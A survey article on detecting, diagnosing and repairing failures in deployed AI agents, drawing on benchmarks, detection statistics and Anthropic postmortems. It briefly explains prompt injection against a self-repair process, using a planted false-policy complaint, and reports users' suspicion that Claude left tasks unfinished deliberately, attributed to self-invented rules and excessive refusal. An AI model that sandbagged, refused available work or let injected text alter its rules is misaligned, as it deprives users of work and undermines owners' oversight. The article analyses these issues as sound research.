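# Automated debugging and self-repair in deployed AI agents: what exists and what stands in the way

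## Production agents, how they fail, and what self-repair would require

Automated debugging of AI agents uses software instead of an engineer to detect that an agent has failed, find the cause, and change something so that the same failure does not recur. In self-repair, the agent does some or all of this to itself. Both have become practical concerns because companies now give agents consequential work, such as writing code and handling money. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) use the example of loan approval at a bank to describe how organisations automate one piece of a workflow at a time, with little study of the security, compliance and functional risks this brings to the rest of the business.

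### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is any function the model can invoke, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. The model only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, supplies the instructions, turns the model's text into tool calls, stores the memory, enforces permissions and runs the loop of model and tool calls. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are harnesses. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a harness bound to a model, with its own documents, tools, credentials and network access. The distinction between harness and model matters for repair because much of an agent's behaviour depends on the harness, which its owner can edit, while a company that rents its model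 usually cannot change the model's weights.

Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, for "reason and act". The model writes its reasoning and proposes an action. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. The recorded sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results is called the trajectory. According to Huo and colleagues, an agent resolving an issue in a software project often takes more than 40 steps. A long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), most of them irrelevant to any particular failure.

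An agent can follow a different trajectory each time it receives the same request. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw at step 2 may lead to a different search query, which returns different documents and so changes the text the model works from afterward. The environment varies too, since tools return noisy or incomplete results and databases change between runs. Huo and colleagues compare the effect to flaky tests in conventional software, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the program. A developer with only one failed run may therefore be unable to tell whether it was caused by a defect, an unlucky draw or a temporary condition in the environment.

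An agent that looks reliable at each step can still fail often over a long task. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and that the agent never recovers from an error. A 40-step run then succeeds with probability 0.99^40, or about 67%. Real agents recover from some errors, but an early error also makes later ones more likely, so the actual success rate could be higher or lower.

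### Failures and faults

A failure is a run in which the agent's result or behavior is wrong by the standard of the task. A fault is the defect that causes such failures.

An online shop runs a customer-service agent, and a customer asks to return a coat 45 days after delivery. At step 3 the agent searches the shop's internal documents and opens a refund policy that allows returns for 60 days. The shop has since cut the limit to 30 days, but nobody deleted the old page. In steps 4 to 8 the agent looks up the order, confirms the delivery date, compares it with the 60-day limit and works out the refund, all correctly. At step 9 it calls the payment tool and refunds the coat. Every tool call reports success, the customer is satisfied, and no error message appears.

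The failure is the wrong payment at step 9, and the fault is the outdated page, which will keep causing wrong refunds as long as the agent can find it. Step 3 is the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Someone who read only the last few steps would find sound reasoning from a false premise.

More than one thing could be named as the fault. The shop could delete the outdated page, change the search tool to return current documents first, or instruct the agent to check the date of any policy before relying on it. Any of these would probably have prevented this refund, but deleting the page fixes only one document, while changing the search tool also covers outdated pages that nobody has found yet. Requiring a human to approve refunds would block the harm without fixing the fault.

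Faults can lie in the model, the instructions, the tools, the memory, the data, the environment, or the coordination between several agents. Model faults are the most familiar. Bouzenia and Pradel, cited by Huo and colleagues, studied 120 trajectories of coding agents and found that some agents reasoned incoherently, failed to take tool output into account, or repeated the same action in a loop. Instructions can also do harm. In another study cited by Huo and colleagues, covering some 10,000 trajectories, a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. Memory becomes a source of faults once agents store lessons from earlier runs, because those lessons can be wrong or contradict one another. Environment faults include timeouts, unreachable services and data formats that change without notice.

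Tool and coordination faults are harder to assign to a single component. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe an agent that said it had no web access because its browser tool was disabled, although it could have fetched the pages with a shell script. They also found that lead agents filed finished documents before getting replies from the agents they had asked for help. This happened more often as teams grew. In both cases, the fault could lie with the model or with a harness that didn't give it clear information about its tools or pending requests.

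Most of these failures don't cause a crash. A conventional program often stops with an error at or near the mistake, but an agent can make a bad decision at step 7 whose effects appear only at step 50, or never. In its engineering guidance on evaluating agents, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked when the database contains no reservation. Comparing the transcript with the outcome would catch that failure but not the refund error, where the transcript and the payment database agree and only the current policy shows that both are wrong.

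### How agents fail in practice

Several later studies of agent failure build on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks. The first version drew on more than 200 tasks and six expert annotators. The later version covers 1,642 trajectories and sorts failures into 14 modes under three headings: flawed specification and system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the result.

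Most of the failure modes are mundane. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown for the taxonomy in which disobeying an explicit task instruction accounts for 11.8%, approving an erroneous output for 9.1%, drifting away from the task for 7.4%, continuing when the agent should have asked for clarification for 6.8%, and stopping too early for 6.2%. Agents withholding information from one another accounts for 0.8%, and misalignment between agents makes up 32.3% in total. The shares across all 14 modes add up to roughly 100%, so they appear to be proportions of labelled failures, not of runs.

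These proportions deserve less trust than the list of modes. A language model assigned most of the labels, and the systems ran on models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, which are now several generations old. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applies the taxonomy to newer models doing investigation tasks and compares failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification, in which the agent checks a wrong result and passes it, separated the two groups best:

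| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of that gap is true by definition, because a run in which the agent checked its final answer and still got it wrong must contain a mistaken check. The right-hand column is more informative, as it shows that half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained a mistaken check. An alarm that fired on every mistaken check would therefore stop many runs that were going to succeed.

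Shekkizhar and colleagues studied more recent systems, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. They derived their own set of 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs over 488 scenarios. The agents acted for different people or organisations, and each held documents that the others could not see. No agent in any run fetched a source again to check another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes redid a calculation. In one antitrust case, the final document listed an expert report as "not provided", but another agent in the directory held the report and the lead agent had never asked for it. Such lapses often did not show in the overall task score, because it gave credit for the finished document.

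The researchers designed these scenarios to expose failures between agents, and no agent could finish one alone, so the frequencies do not apply to a single agent inside one company. The lack of checking probably does apply to some extent, because it appears in MAST, in the newer runs classified with MAST, and in a taxonomy that a different group built on different tasks and much stronger models. The refund agent fails in a similar way when it opens a policy page and assumes it is current.

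### Repairing software, repairing agents, and agents repairing themselves

People use the phrase "self-healing" for at least three activities, and evidence about one of them is often weak evidence about the others.

An agent can repair other software, as when a coding agent fixes a bug in the shop's payment program. This task is easier to approach because the program is separate from the agent, behaves much the same way each time, and usually comes with tests. Success at it shows that the model understands code, but not that the model could discover why it paid for the coat.

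A second system can repair an agent. The shop might run a nightly process that compares each refund with the policy in force, traces any wrong refund back to the outdated page the agent opened at step 3, and removes that page. Such a process can use information the agent never had. It is less independent if it runs on the same model and searches the same documents, because it may well open the same outdated page and judge the refund correct.

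An agent can also repair itself. During a run, it might notice at step 8 that the policy has an old date and search for a newer one. Between runs, it might write a note in its memory to check policy dates in future. In both cases, the model that made the mistake also has to recognise it. Lasting changes to an agent's own behaviour also raise the question of who audits them, which Huo and colleagues leave open.

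### Earlier attempts at self-repairing systems

The goal of building computer systems that repair themselves predates language models. In October 2001 IBM published a manifesto arguing that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. It proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described systems that would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves according to goals that administrators gave them. Each unit would pair a managed element, such as a database or a printer, with an autonomic manager that repeatedly monitors the element, analyses what it observes, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at each step. When a second system repairs an agent, it acts as the autonomic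 manager and the agent is the managed element. Kephart and Chess expected the distinction between manager and managed element to fade eventually, which would bring the design closer to true self-repair.

Kephart and Chess's main example is more modest than the vision, because it automates detection, reversal and diagnosis but not repair. An accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules, and within minutes automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system immediately returns to its old version. A diagnostic component then uses log files and a map of the dependencies between modules to infer which of the three caused the fault, and sends a report to a human developer, who debugs the module. Elsewhere, Kephart and Chess describe systems that install a known patch when one matches the diagnosis and alert a programmer when none does.

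Recovery-oriented computing, a joint project of Stanford and Berkeley, began from a gloomier premise. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, argued that failures of hardware, software and people are inevitable, and that designers should put their effort into recovery. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), gave the arithmetic. Availability, the fraction of time for which a system works, is

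A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. A service that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to recover has an availability of about 99.0%. Cutting recovery to 5 hours raises that to about 99.5%, exactly as much as doubling the time between failures would, because only the ratio of the two quantities matters. Recovery time is also much easier to measure than the interval between rare failures.

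One of the project's tools restarted only the affected part of a system, which cut recovery time for a satellite ground station by a factor of three to four. Another let the operators of a mail server undo their own mistakes. A third, Pinpoint, tagged requests as they passed through a web service and compared failed requests with successful ones to find the faulty component. In a later summary, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, Fox recommended making operations such as a restart cause so little disruption that a system could tolerate false alarms. Imperfect machine-learning detectors could then trigger these operations.

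Some of this transfers to agents, especially the emphasis on undo, but two parts fit the refund case poorly. Restarting works by returning a program to a well-tested starting state, but the shop's agent would restart with the outdated page still in its documents. The availability formula counts only downtime, so an agent that ran all year while paying wrong refunds would score 100%.

Automatic program repair took on the step that Kephart and Chess had largely left to the developer. A typical system receives a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug, then generates candidate changes and keeps those that pass every test. GenProg, an early and much-studied example from 2009, deleted statements or replaced them with others from the same program. Passing the tests was weak evidence of a correct repair. Qi and colleagues examined GenProg's results on a set of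 C programs and found that 104 of the 110 patches that passed had overfitted, meaning they satisfied the tests without properly fixing the program. Prophet, a later system that learned from human-written patches, correctly repaired 18 of 69 bugs in a standard collection.

This problem is worse for agents, because a request may have several acceptable answers and few owners have written down what counts as wrong. If the shop's only test were the failed coat refund, a new instruction to decline every return would pass it.

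### Five conditions for self-repair

An agent system that repairs itself, with or without the help of a second system, has to meet five conditions:

1. The system notices the failure.
2. It locates the cause.
3. It finds a change and shows that the change removes the cause.
4. It applies the change without doing worse damage.
5. Outsiders cannot turn the repair process against its owner.

Noticing the failure in the refund case requires comparing the payment with a policy that the agent never opened, so the policy isn't in the recorded trajectory. Locating the cause requires tracing back from step 9 to step 3, past five steps of correct work. One correct rerun doesn't show that a change removed the cause, because the agent may have found the newer page by chance. Applying the change safely means, for example, not deleting a page that still governs purchases made before the limit changed.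 Recovering the money already paid is a separate task.

The first four conditions must be met in sequence, so the chance of a successful repair is the chance of noticing the failure, times the chance of locating the cause once the failure is noticed, and so on through the other two. If, for illustration, each step succeeded 80% of the time, the repair would succeed about 41% of the time. A repair system can therefore fail more often than it succeeds even when each component performs respectably in its own evaluation.

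A partial chain is still useful when a person completes it. Kephart and Chess expected automation to arrive in stages, with systems first collecting information for administrators, then suggesting actions, and only later making low-level decisions themselves. A tool that detects wrong refunds and points to step 3 saves an engineer most of the search, even if the engineer then writes the fix. Errors along the chain also differ in how much harm they do. A false alarm that sends a run to a human reviewer wastes a few minutes, whereas a wrong edit to the shared instructions affects every later customer.

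Security is a separate problem from the chain, because an attacker can exploit a repair process that works as designed. Kephart and Chess warned in 2003 that anyone who altered the high-level policies of a self-managing system would gain far more leverage than they would over an ordinary system. Agents make such tampering easier because they take in instructions and data as the same kind of text. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent will follow them. Suppose the shop's repair process learns from customer complaints, and a customer falsely writes that the return limit is now 90 days and that the agent was wrong to refuse a return. If the process changes the policy page to match the complaint, the false limit will apply to every later refund.

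## Noticing that an agent has failed

The shop's agent could refund the coat without raising an error because the parts of an agent mostly exchange text. In a conventional program, a function that expects a number raises an error when it receives a word, but a language model will continue from almost any text. The payment tool didn't raise an error either, because it received a real order number and a plausible amount. A harness can check that a tool call has the correct form, but it usually can't check whether the agent should have made the call.

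### The oracle problem

In software testing, a "test oracle" is whatever decides whether an output is correct. Many tasks have no oracle, which is known as the oracle problem. Huo and colleagues consider this problem especially acute for agents because the same request can have several acceptable answers, and which ones are acceptable depends on the context and on who is asking. For example, a product manager and a technical lead may need different explanations of the same fault. A check has to accept all the acceptable answers while still rejecting the wrong ones.

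Some of the shop agent's outputs can be checked against an oracle. For example, the current policy determines whether a customer may return a coat after 45 days. There is no such source for judging whether the agent explained a refusal clearly and politely, and two competent reviewers might disagree about it.

Benchmarks can detect failure because they define the correct result in advance. Huo and colleagues cite τ-bench and OSWorld, which check the system's state after the agent finishes instead of relying on its final message. Live requests have no predefined result, so a detector that relies on one in testing will not have it in production.

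Testers can catch some defects without knowing the right answer. In property-based testing, they state a rule that every output must satisfy, for example that a refund never exceeds the price paid. In metamorphic testing, they change the input in a way that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name, and check that the decision stays the same. Neither method would have caught the coat refund, since the amount was within the price and the agent would have applied the same wrong limit whatever the customer's name.

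### Recording trajectories

A detector can only use recorded data. Commercial and open-source products such as LangSmith and Langfuse record model calls and tool calls. OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for monitoring data, is trying to make these records interchangeable. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. For a call to an agent, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's name and version, the model requested, the model that generated the response, the sampling settings, the input and output token counts, and the reason the model stopped.

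The conventions require the error field only when an operation ends in an error. The coat refund ended normally, so the field would be empty. The conventions also make the system instructions and chat history opt-in. An owner might leave them off because messages contain customers' personal data and take up a lot of storage. That owner would know that the agent ran, which model it used and how many tokens it used, but would have no record of what the customer asked or what the model read.

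The format is also still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the conventions for generative AI. Version 1.38 added an event for evaluations, and version 1.40 added a span for document retrieval, the step where the refund went wrong. In May 2026 the conventions still had "Development" status.

Automatic checking of agent runs lags behind recording them. Huo and colleagues observe that recording products are usually separate from the frameworks developers use to write tests. A developer may find and fix a mistake by reading a trajectory but never add an automatic check for it in later runs.

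### Errors, rules, judges and complaints

Hard errors, such as timeouts, rejected tool calls and crashed processes, are the easiest sign of failure to detect, and a harness can count them with almost no mistakes. But this count misses every failure in which the tools worked. It can also flag successful runs as failures, because an agent often hits an error, tries something else and succeeds.

An agent's owner can add rules that check its tool calls. The shop could block any refund above a set amount, or any refund the agent tries to issue without looking up the order. A rule that compared the delivery date with the 30-day limit would have stopped the coat refund. But someone has to think of each rule beforehand and update it whenever the policy changes, and the shop had already failed to keep its documents up to date. Developers also write few tests for this kind of protection. In the open-source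 agent projects that Huo and colleagues cite, only about 7–8% of tests cover security, performance, resilience and similar requirements.

A model judge is a second language model that reads a trajectory or its result and grades it. It can assess things that no rule describes, such as whether a refusal was polite. But it may lack a fact it needs to grade correctly. A judge that saw only the refund trajectory would probably approve it, because every step follows from the page the agent read. It would probably reject the trajectory if it also had the current policy.

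Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a small test of how much the choice of model and context matters. A bug in the coding agent Claude Code had passed both human and automated review. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change, with the other code repositories it needed for context. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and the reviewer was reading code rather than an agent's trajectory. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the same reviewer raises on sound changes. The test also leaves open the harder question of whether a model can judge its own output.

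User complaints need no oracle, because the user judges whether the agent failed. But they are a skewed sample of failures. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses a refund will probably complain, while one who wrongly receives a refund has no reason to.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a day and fails on 2% of them. The shop installs a detector that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs. It flags 180 of the 200 failed runs and 490 of the 9,800 good ones, so the shop gets 670 alarms a day, of which only about 27% are right.

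In general, if p is the failure rate, r the share of failures the detector catches and f the share of good runs it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

When failures are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends far more on f, the share of good runs flagged, than on r, the share of failures caught. If the detector caught every failure but still flagged 5% of good runs, 29% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 90% of failures but flagged only 0.5% of good runs, 79% would be correct. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the original 670 alarms would take about 56 hours, or seven eight-hour workdays, and the detector would still miss 20 failures.

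The same detector would look excellent on a typical benchmark, where agents fail much more often. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analyses collections of coding runs, in one of which 52% of runs failed. At that failure rate, about 95% of the detector's alarms would be right.

A shop that can't check every alarm could watch the daily total instead. This works for large changes, but smaller ones can take days to detect. Suppose a new fault adds 20 failures a day to the usual 200, producing about 17 extra alarms. If runs fail independently, the daily total of alarms has a standard deviation of about 25 from chance alone, so the increase wouldn't stand out on any one day. The extra alarms would take about nine days to add up to twice the standard deviation of the total over that period. Some faults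 don't change the statistics at all. When the shop cut its return limit to 30 days, the agent went on refunding as before, so the number of refunds would have stayed about the same.

### Predicting failure or recognising a hard task

Several research groups have tried to predict failure while a run is still in progress. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. This measure does not depend on the failure rate. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Recent predictors often score between 0.85 and 0.94.

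Two studies from North Carolina State University, published in October and November 2026 with one author in common, give reason to doubt it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use the example of two tasks from the Django software project, each of which the same agent attempted ten times. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs themselves and scores each one by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Of the 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one, 81 give the failed run the higher score, 18 are ties between runs of the same task, and one has the order wrong. With ties counting half, the AUROC is 0.90, even though the predictor can't distinguish a successful attempt at either task from a failed one.

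To see how much of this happens in practice, they used public collections in which the same model had attempted the same task several times. The largest holds 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models using SWE-agent, a coding harness. Another, SWE-rebench, holds 67,074 runs by a single Qwen model. They computed AUROC once over all runs (pooled) and once using only pairs with the same model and task (within-task). More than 99.9% of the pairs in the pooled figure compare different combinations of model and task, so improving from guessing to perfect prediction on the remaining pairs would change that figure by less than 0.001.

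| What the predictor uses | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the model on the task, nothing from the run | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| First 2 to 20 turns | SWE-rebench | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| EarlyEval (a released monitor), before the agent acts | SWE-rebench | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
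| EarlyEval, at the end of the run | SWE-rebench | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

Examining the model's internal activations did not help much either. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on two open models' activations from the first ten turns, and the classifiers averaged 0.509 and 0.513 within task. They also found an error in how one published method evaluates early prediction. It measures after 25% of the run, a point that can't be known until the run ends, so the final length leaks into the score. Measuring after a fixed number of turns instead lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.57.

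The signal grows as a run goes on, at least for weaker agents. Across 17 models in a third collection, within-task AUROC fell as the models got better, from 0.832 for the weakest to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, so ability may not be the cause. If it is, these detectors will become less useful as companies move to better models.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, reached a similar result with more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They took 3,492 runs in which seven models each attempted 500 software issues once, and separated the effects of a hard issue, a weak model, and an attempt that happened to go badly. They measured an issue's difficulty by how many of 16 other models had failed it. Among runs still going at step 20, this score predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.92, compared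 with about 0.62 for predictors based on the trajectory.

Within an issue, Shi and Assunção's trajectory predictors scored about 0.60. This is higher than the results above, but they had only one run per model and issue, so the score reflects comparisons between different models on the same issue. A predictor given only the model's identity scored 0.72. When the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, the trajectory predictors scored 0.42, worse than guessing, which suggests that they had mostly learned to recognise the weaker models. Adding the trajectory score to difficulty and model identity improved the prediction by an amount statistically equivalent to zero in all 18 versions Shi and Assunção tried.

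These results are weaker evidence about better-equipped detectors. Shi and Assunção's predictors were mostly classifiers based on word frequencies, plus one small fine-tuned language model. Neither study tested a leading model that reads the whole trajectory and looks things up. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues discuss one system, FailFast–RestartSmart, that reportedly had more success. It holds back alarms for the first 20 steps and is trained on whether intermediate tests pass. The test results come from outside the agent's own account of its work, and they may be why the system does better. Both studies also drew most of their data from coding.

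A predictor that only recognises hard tasks is still useful, because the shop could use it to send the kinds of request that often fail to a person before the agent starts. But the shop shouldn't treat an alarm from it as evidence about how the current run is going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 before using it to stop runs early became worthwhile.

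### Degraded quality at Anthropic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of times when its products got worse and it was slow to find out why. The company trains the models and runs many of the servers, so its engineers can see far more than an ordinary agent owner can.

Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the reports at first looked like normal variation in feedback, and that the company opened an investigation only in late August. It found three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second bug sometimes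 gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user writing in English might find a Thai word in the reply, or an obvious syntax error in the code. The third, in a compiler, could drop the most probable token. Whether it did so depended on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were on.

Users noticed all this as a general decline. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quoted an Anthropic notice about a 56.5-hour period when Opus 4.1 users may have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling". Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often could not examine the ones that had gone wrong. The first bug ran for 30 days before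 a fix went out on 4 September. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that on 12 September the company added another model to its list of those affected, ten minutes before it announced that it had identified the root causes.

Claude Code's faults in spring 2026 were in the harness. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. On 26 March it shipped a change that was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the harness clear it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep messages short, which made the agent worse at coding. Users complained that Claude Code seemed forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent, and that it chose odd tools.

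The bug in clearing old reasoning passed code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug when they tried to reproduce it. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of testing. The company found a 3% drop on one evaluation only later, when it ran a broader set and removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. The three changes stayed in place for 34, 15 and 4 days. The 34-day change is a slightly different case, since Anthropic's tests had shown a small loss of intelligence and the company thought the extra speed was worth it. Users disagreed, and the company changed its mind. No evaluation could have settled in advance whether that change was a failure, because the answer depended on what users wanted.

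InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo used aggregate statistics from 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, to show that the agent had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing first. The symptoms she reported largely match Anthropic's postmortem, though it does not confirm everything she claimed. Such an audit can detect a change in an agent's behaviour but may not identify the cause.

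By November 2026 some users suspected that Claude was leaving tasks unfinished on purpose. The Russian-language news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) covers Anthropic's denial that it had trained Claude to sabotage users' work. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus said the cause might be excessive caution, because in long sessions the model sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses actions available to it. In the company's own tests, a related model, Mythos 5.2, similarly ended 63% of medium-complexity sessions on open research tasks without running the experiment. Arbus still had to ask users for their session identifiers, because an average over many test sessions doesn't explain why one customer's task stopped.

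Arbus also admitted that it was a mistake to restrict some requests to another model, Fable 5, during its first two days in June without telling users. The restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. To affected users, a hidden restriction would look much like a fault.

### How well detection works today

Current systems can meet the first condition when something outside the trajectory shows whether the run was right. The shop could use ordinary software to compare payments with the policy in force every night. This check would find every refund like the one for the coat, and its false alarms would mostly be goodwill refunds that a manager had approved. The work is in deciding what to compare and keeping the reference up to date.

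When an agent's judgement or work gets worse, detection is slow and depends heavily on users. Anthropic needed weeks to detect such failures, even with many people complaining about the same product. A company with a few hundred runs a day and a fault that affects 1% of them might never collect enough complaints to notice. Monitors that try to warn of failure during a run are even less reliable, and for strong models the ones in these studies did about as well as guessing.

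## Finding the step that caused the failure

The shop's nightly check could show that the coat refund was wrong, but not why the agent paid it. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed run. It starts with runs already known to have failed, so published accuracy figures leave out failures that nobody noticed.

### The decisive step

Most researchers define the cause of a failure by asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at one step. Write the trajectory as τ = (s₁, s₂, …, s_T), and let Z(τ) equal 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Keep every step before step i, replace step i with a correct action, and let the agent continue from there. If τ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the resulting run, the decisive step is

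t* = min { i : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 },

the earliest step whose correction turns the failure into a success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this definition and notes that several steps of one run may meet the condition. It takes the earliest because the benchmarks do.

Several steps of the refund run meet this criterion, because correcting any one of them would have prevented the payment. At step 3, the agent could have opened the current policy. When it compared the delivery date with the 60-day limit, it could have noticed that the page was old and searched again. At step 9, it could have declined the refund. The rule selects step 3 only because it came first.

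An even earlier step might also qualify. If the agent had used step 2 to ask a manager for the current limit, it would have refused the refund, although nothing was wrong with its original step 2. Annotators therefore must decide which steps were mistakes before applying the formula. The formula also assumes that a corrected run always ends the same way, but an agent may continue differently each time. Correcting step 3 might make nine runs in ten succeed, and correcting step 9 might make all of them succeed, but the label would not show that difference.

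*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) instead describes the decisive step as the one at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. In the refund run that would be step 9, because the agent could still have checked the policy until it made the payment. An engineer needs to know about step 3 to remove the fault and step 9 to place a safeguard. *DCFA* (2026) separates the decisive error from the mistake that sets off a chain of faulty reasoning, which a system called *AgentDebug* tries to find, and from the full list of errors in a run. A method can do well at finding one of these and badly at finding another.

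### Who&When

Most work on failure attribution uses Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm generated the teams for 126 of these runs, and their logs average about 9 steps. The other 58 runs come from hand-crafted systems, and their logs average about 29 steps. Annotators assigned each run one responsible agent and one decisive step, so the labels depend on their judgement of whether correcting that step would have prevented the failure.

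The benchmark paper tests three ways of using a language model to find the mistake. In the first, the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step. In the second, it reads the log one step at a time and decides whether each step was the mistake. The third is a binary search, in which the model judges which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

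Each approach has a weakness. A model that reads the whole log at once may overlook one bad line among thousands. A model that reads step by step has to judge each step before seeing its consequences. Binary search can't recover from a wrong choice, and a log of 32 steps requires five choices. If the model made each one correctly 80% of the time, it would reach the right step 33% of the time.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, tested all three methods with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without giving it the correct answer to the task. On the algorithm-generated runs, GPT-4o found the decisive step 15% of the time from the whole log, 21% step by step and 22% by binary search. On the hand-crafted runs, it found the step 7%, 14% and 5% of the time, respectively.

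Identifying the responsible agent is easier than identifying the step, because a team has only a few agents and a model that picks the wrong step can still pick the right agent. Identifying the agent doesn't help a company like the shop, which has only one.

### Accuracy with current models

Newer models are much better at this. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five recent commercial models on part of Who&When:

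| Model | Agent, algorithm-generated | Step, algorithm-generated | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The ranking of these models means little. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted runs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the longer logs is a single run. With ten correct answers out of 28, Opus 5's true rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 54%. But on the longer logs, every model shows a large gap between its accuracy at identifying the agent and its accuracy at identifying the step (46 percentage points for Opus 5).

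Zheng and colleagues argue that models often contain the answer without expressing it. They gave the logs to seven small open models (0.5–7 billion parameters) and recorded each model's internal activations at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the labelled faulty step from the others. On the algorithm-generated runs, the probes found the right step 37–48% of the time, compared with 24% for the best result from prompting any of the same models. In a second experiment, called grafting, they identified the parts of a model that attended most to the faulty step and the parts that most influenced its answer. Shifting the answer towards the step that received the most attention raised accuracy to 22–38%.

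The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled runs, while the prompted models saw no labels. Some of its advantage may come from patterns in the benchmark, such as where the labelled mistakes tend to fall in a log. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra beat every probe on both kinds of run. Zheng and colleagues report that, on the hand-crafted runs, the commercial models scored 25–39% and the small ones 0–11% with the same kind of prompting. That lead looks considerable, though they call it modest. They also conclude that a larger model alone isn't enough to solve the problem.

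*Who&When Pro*, released in July 2026, addresses the original benchmark's small size and uncertain labels. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserts an error there, and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps the run only if the error turns success into failure, so the decisive step is known without anyone having to judge it afterwards. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, covering 18 types of error.

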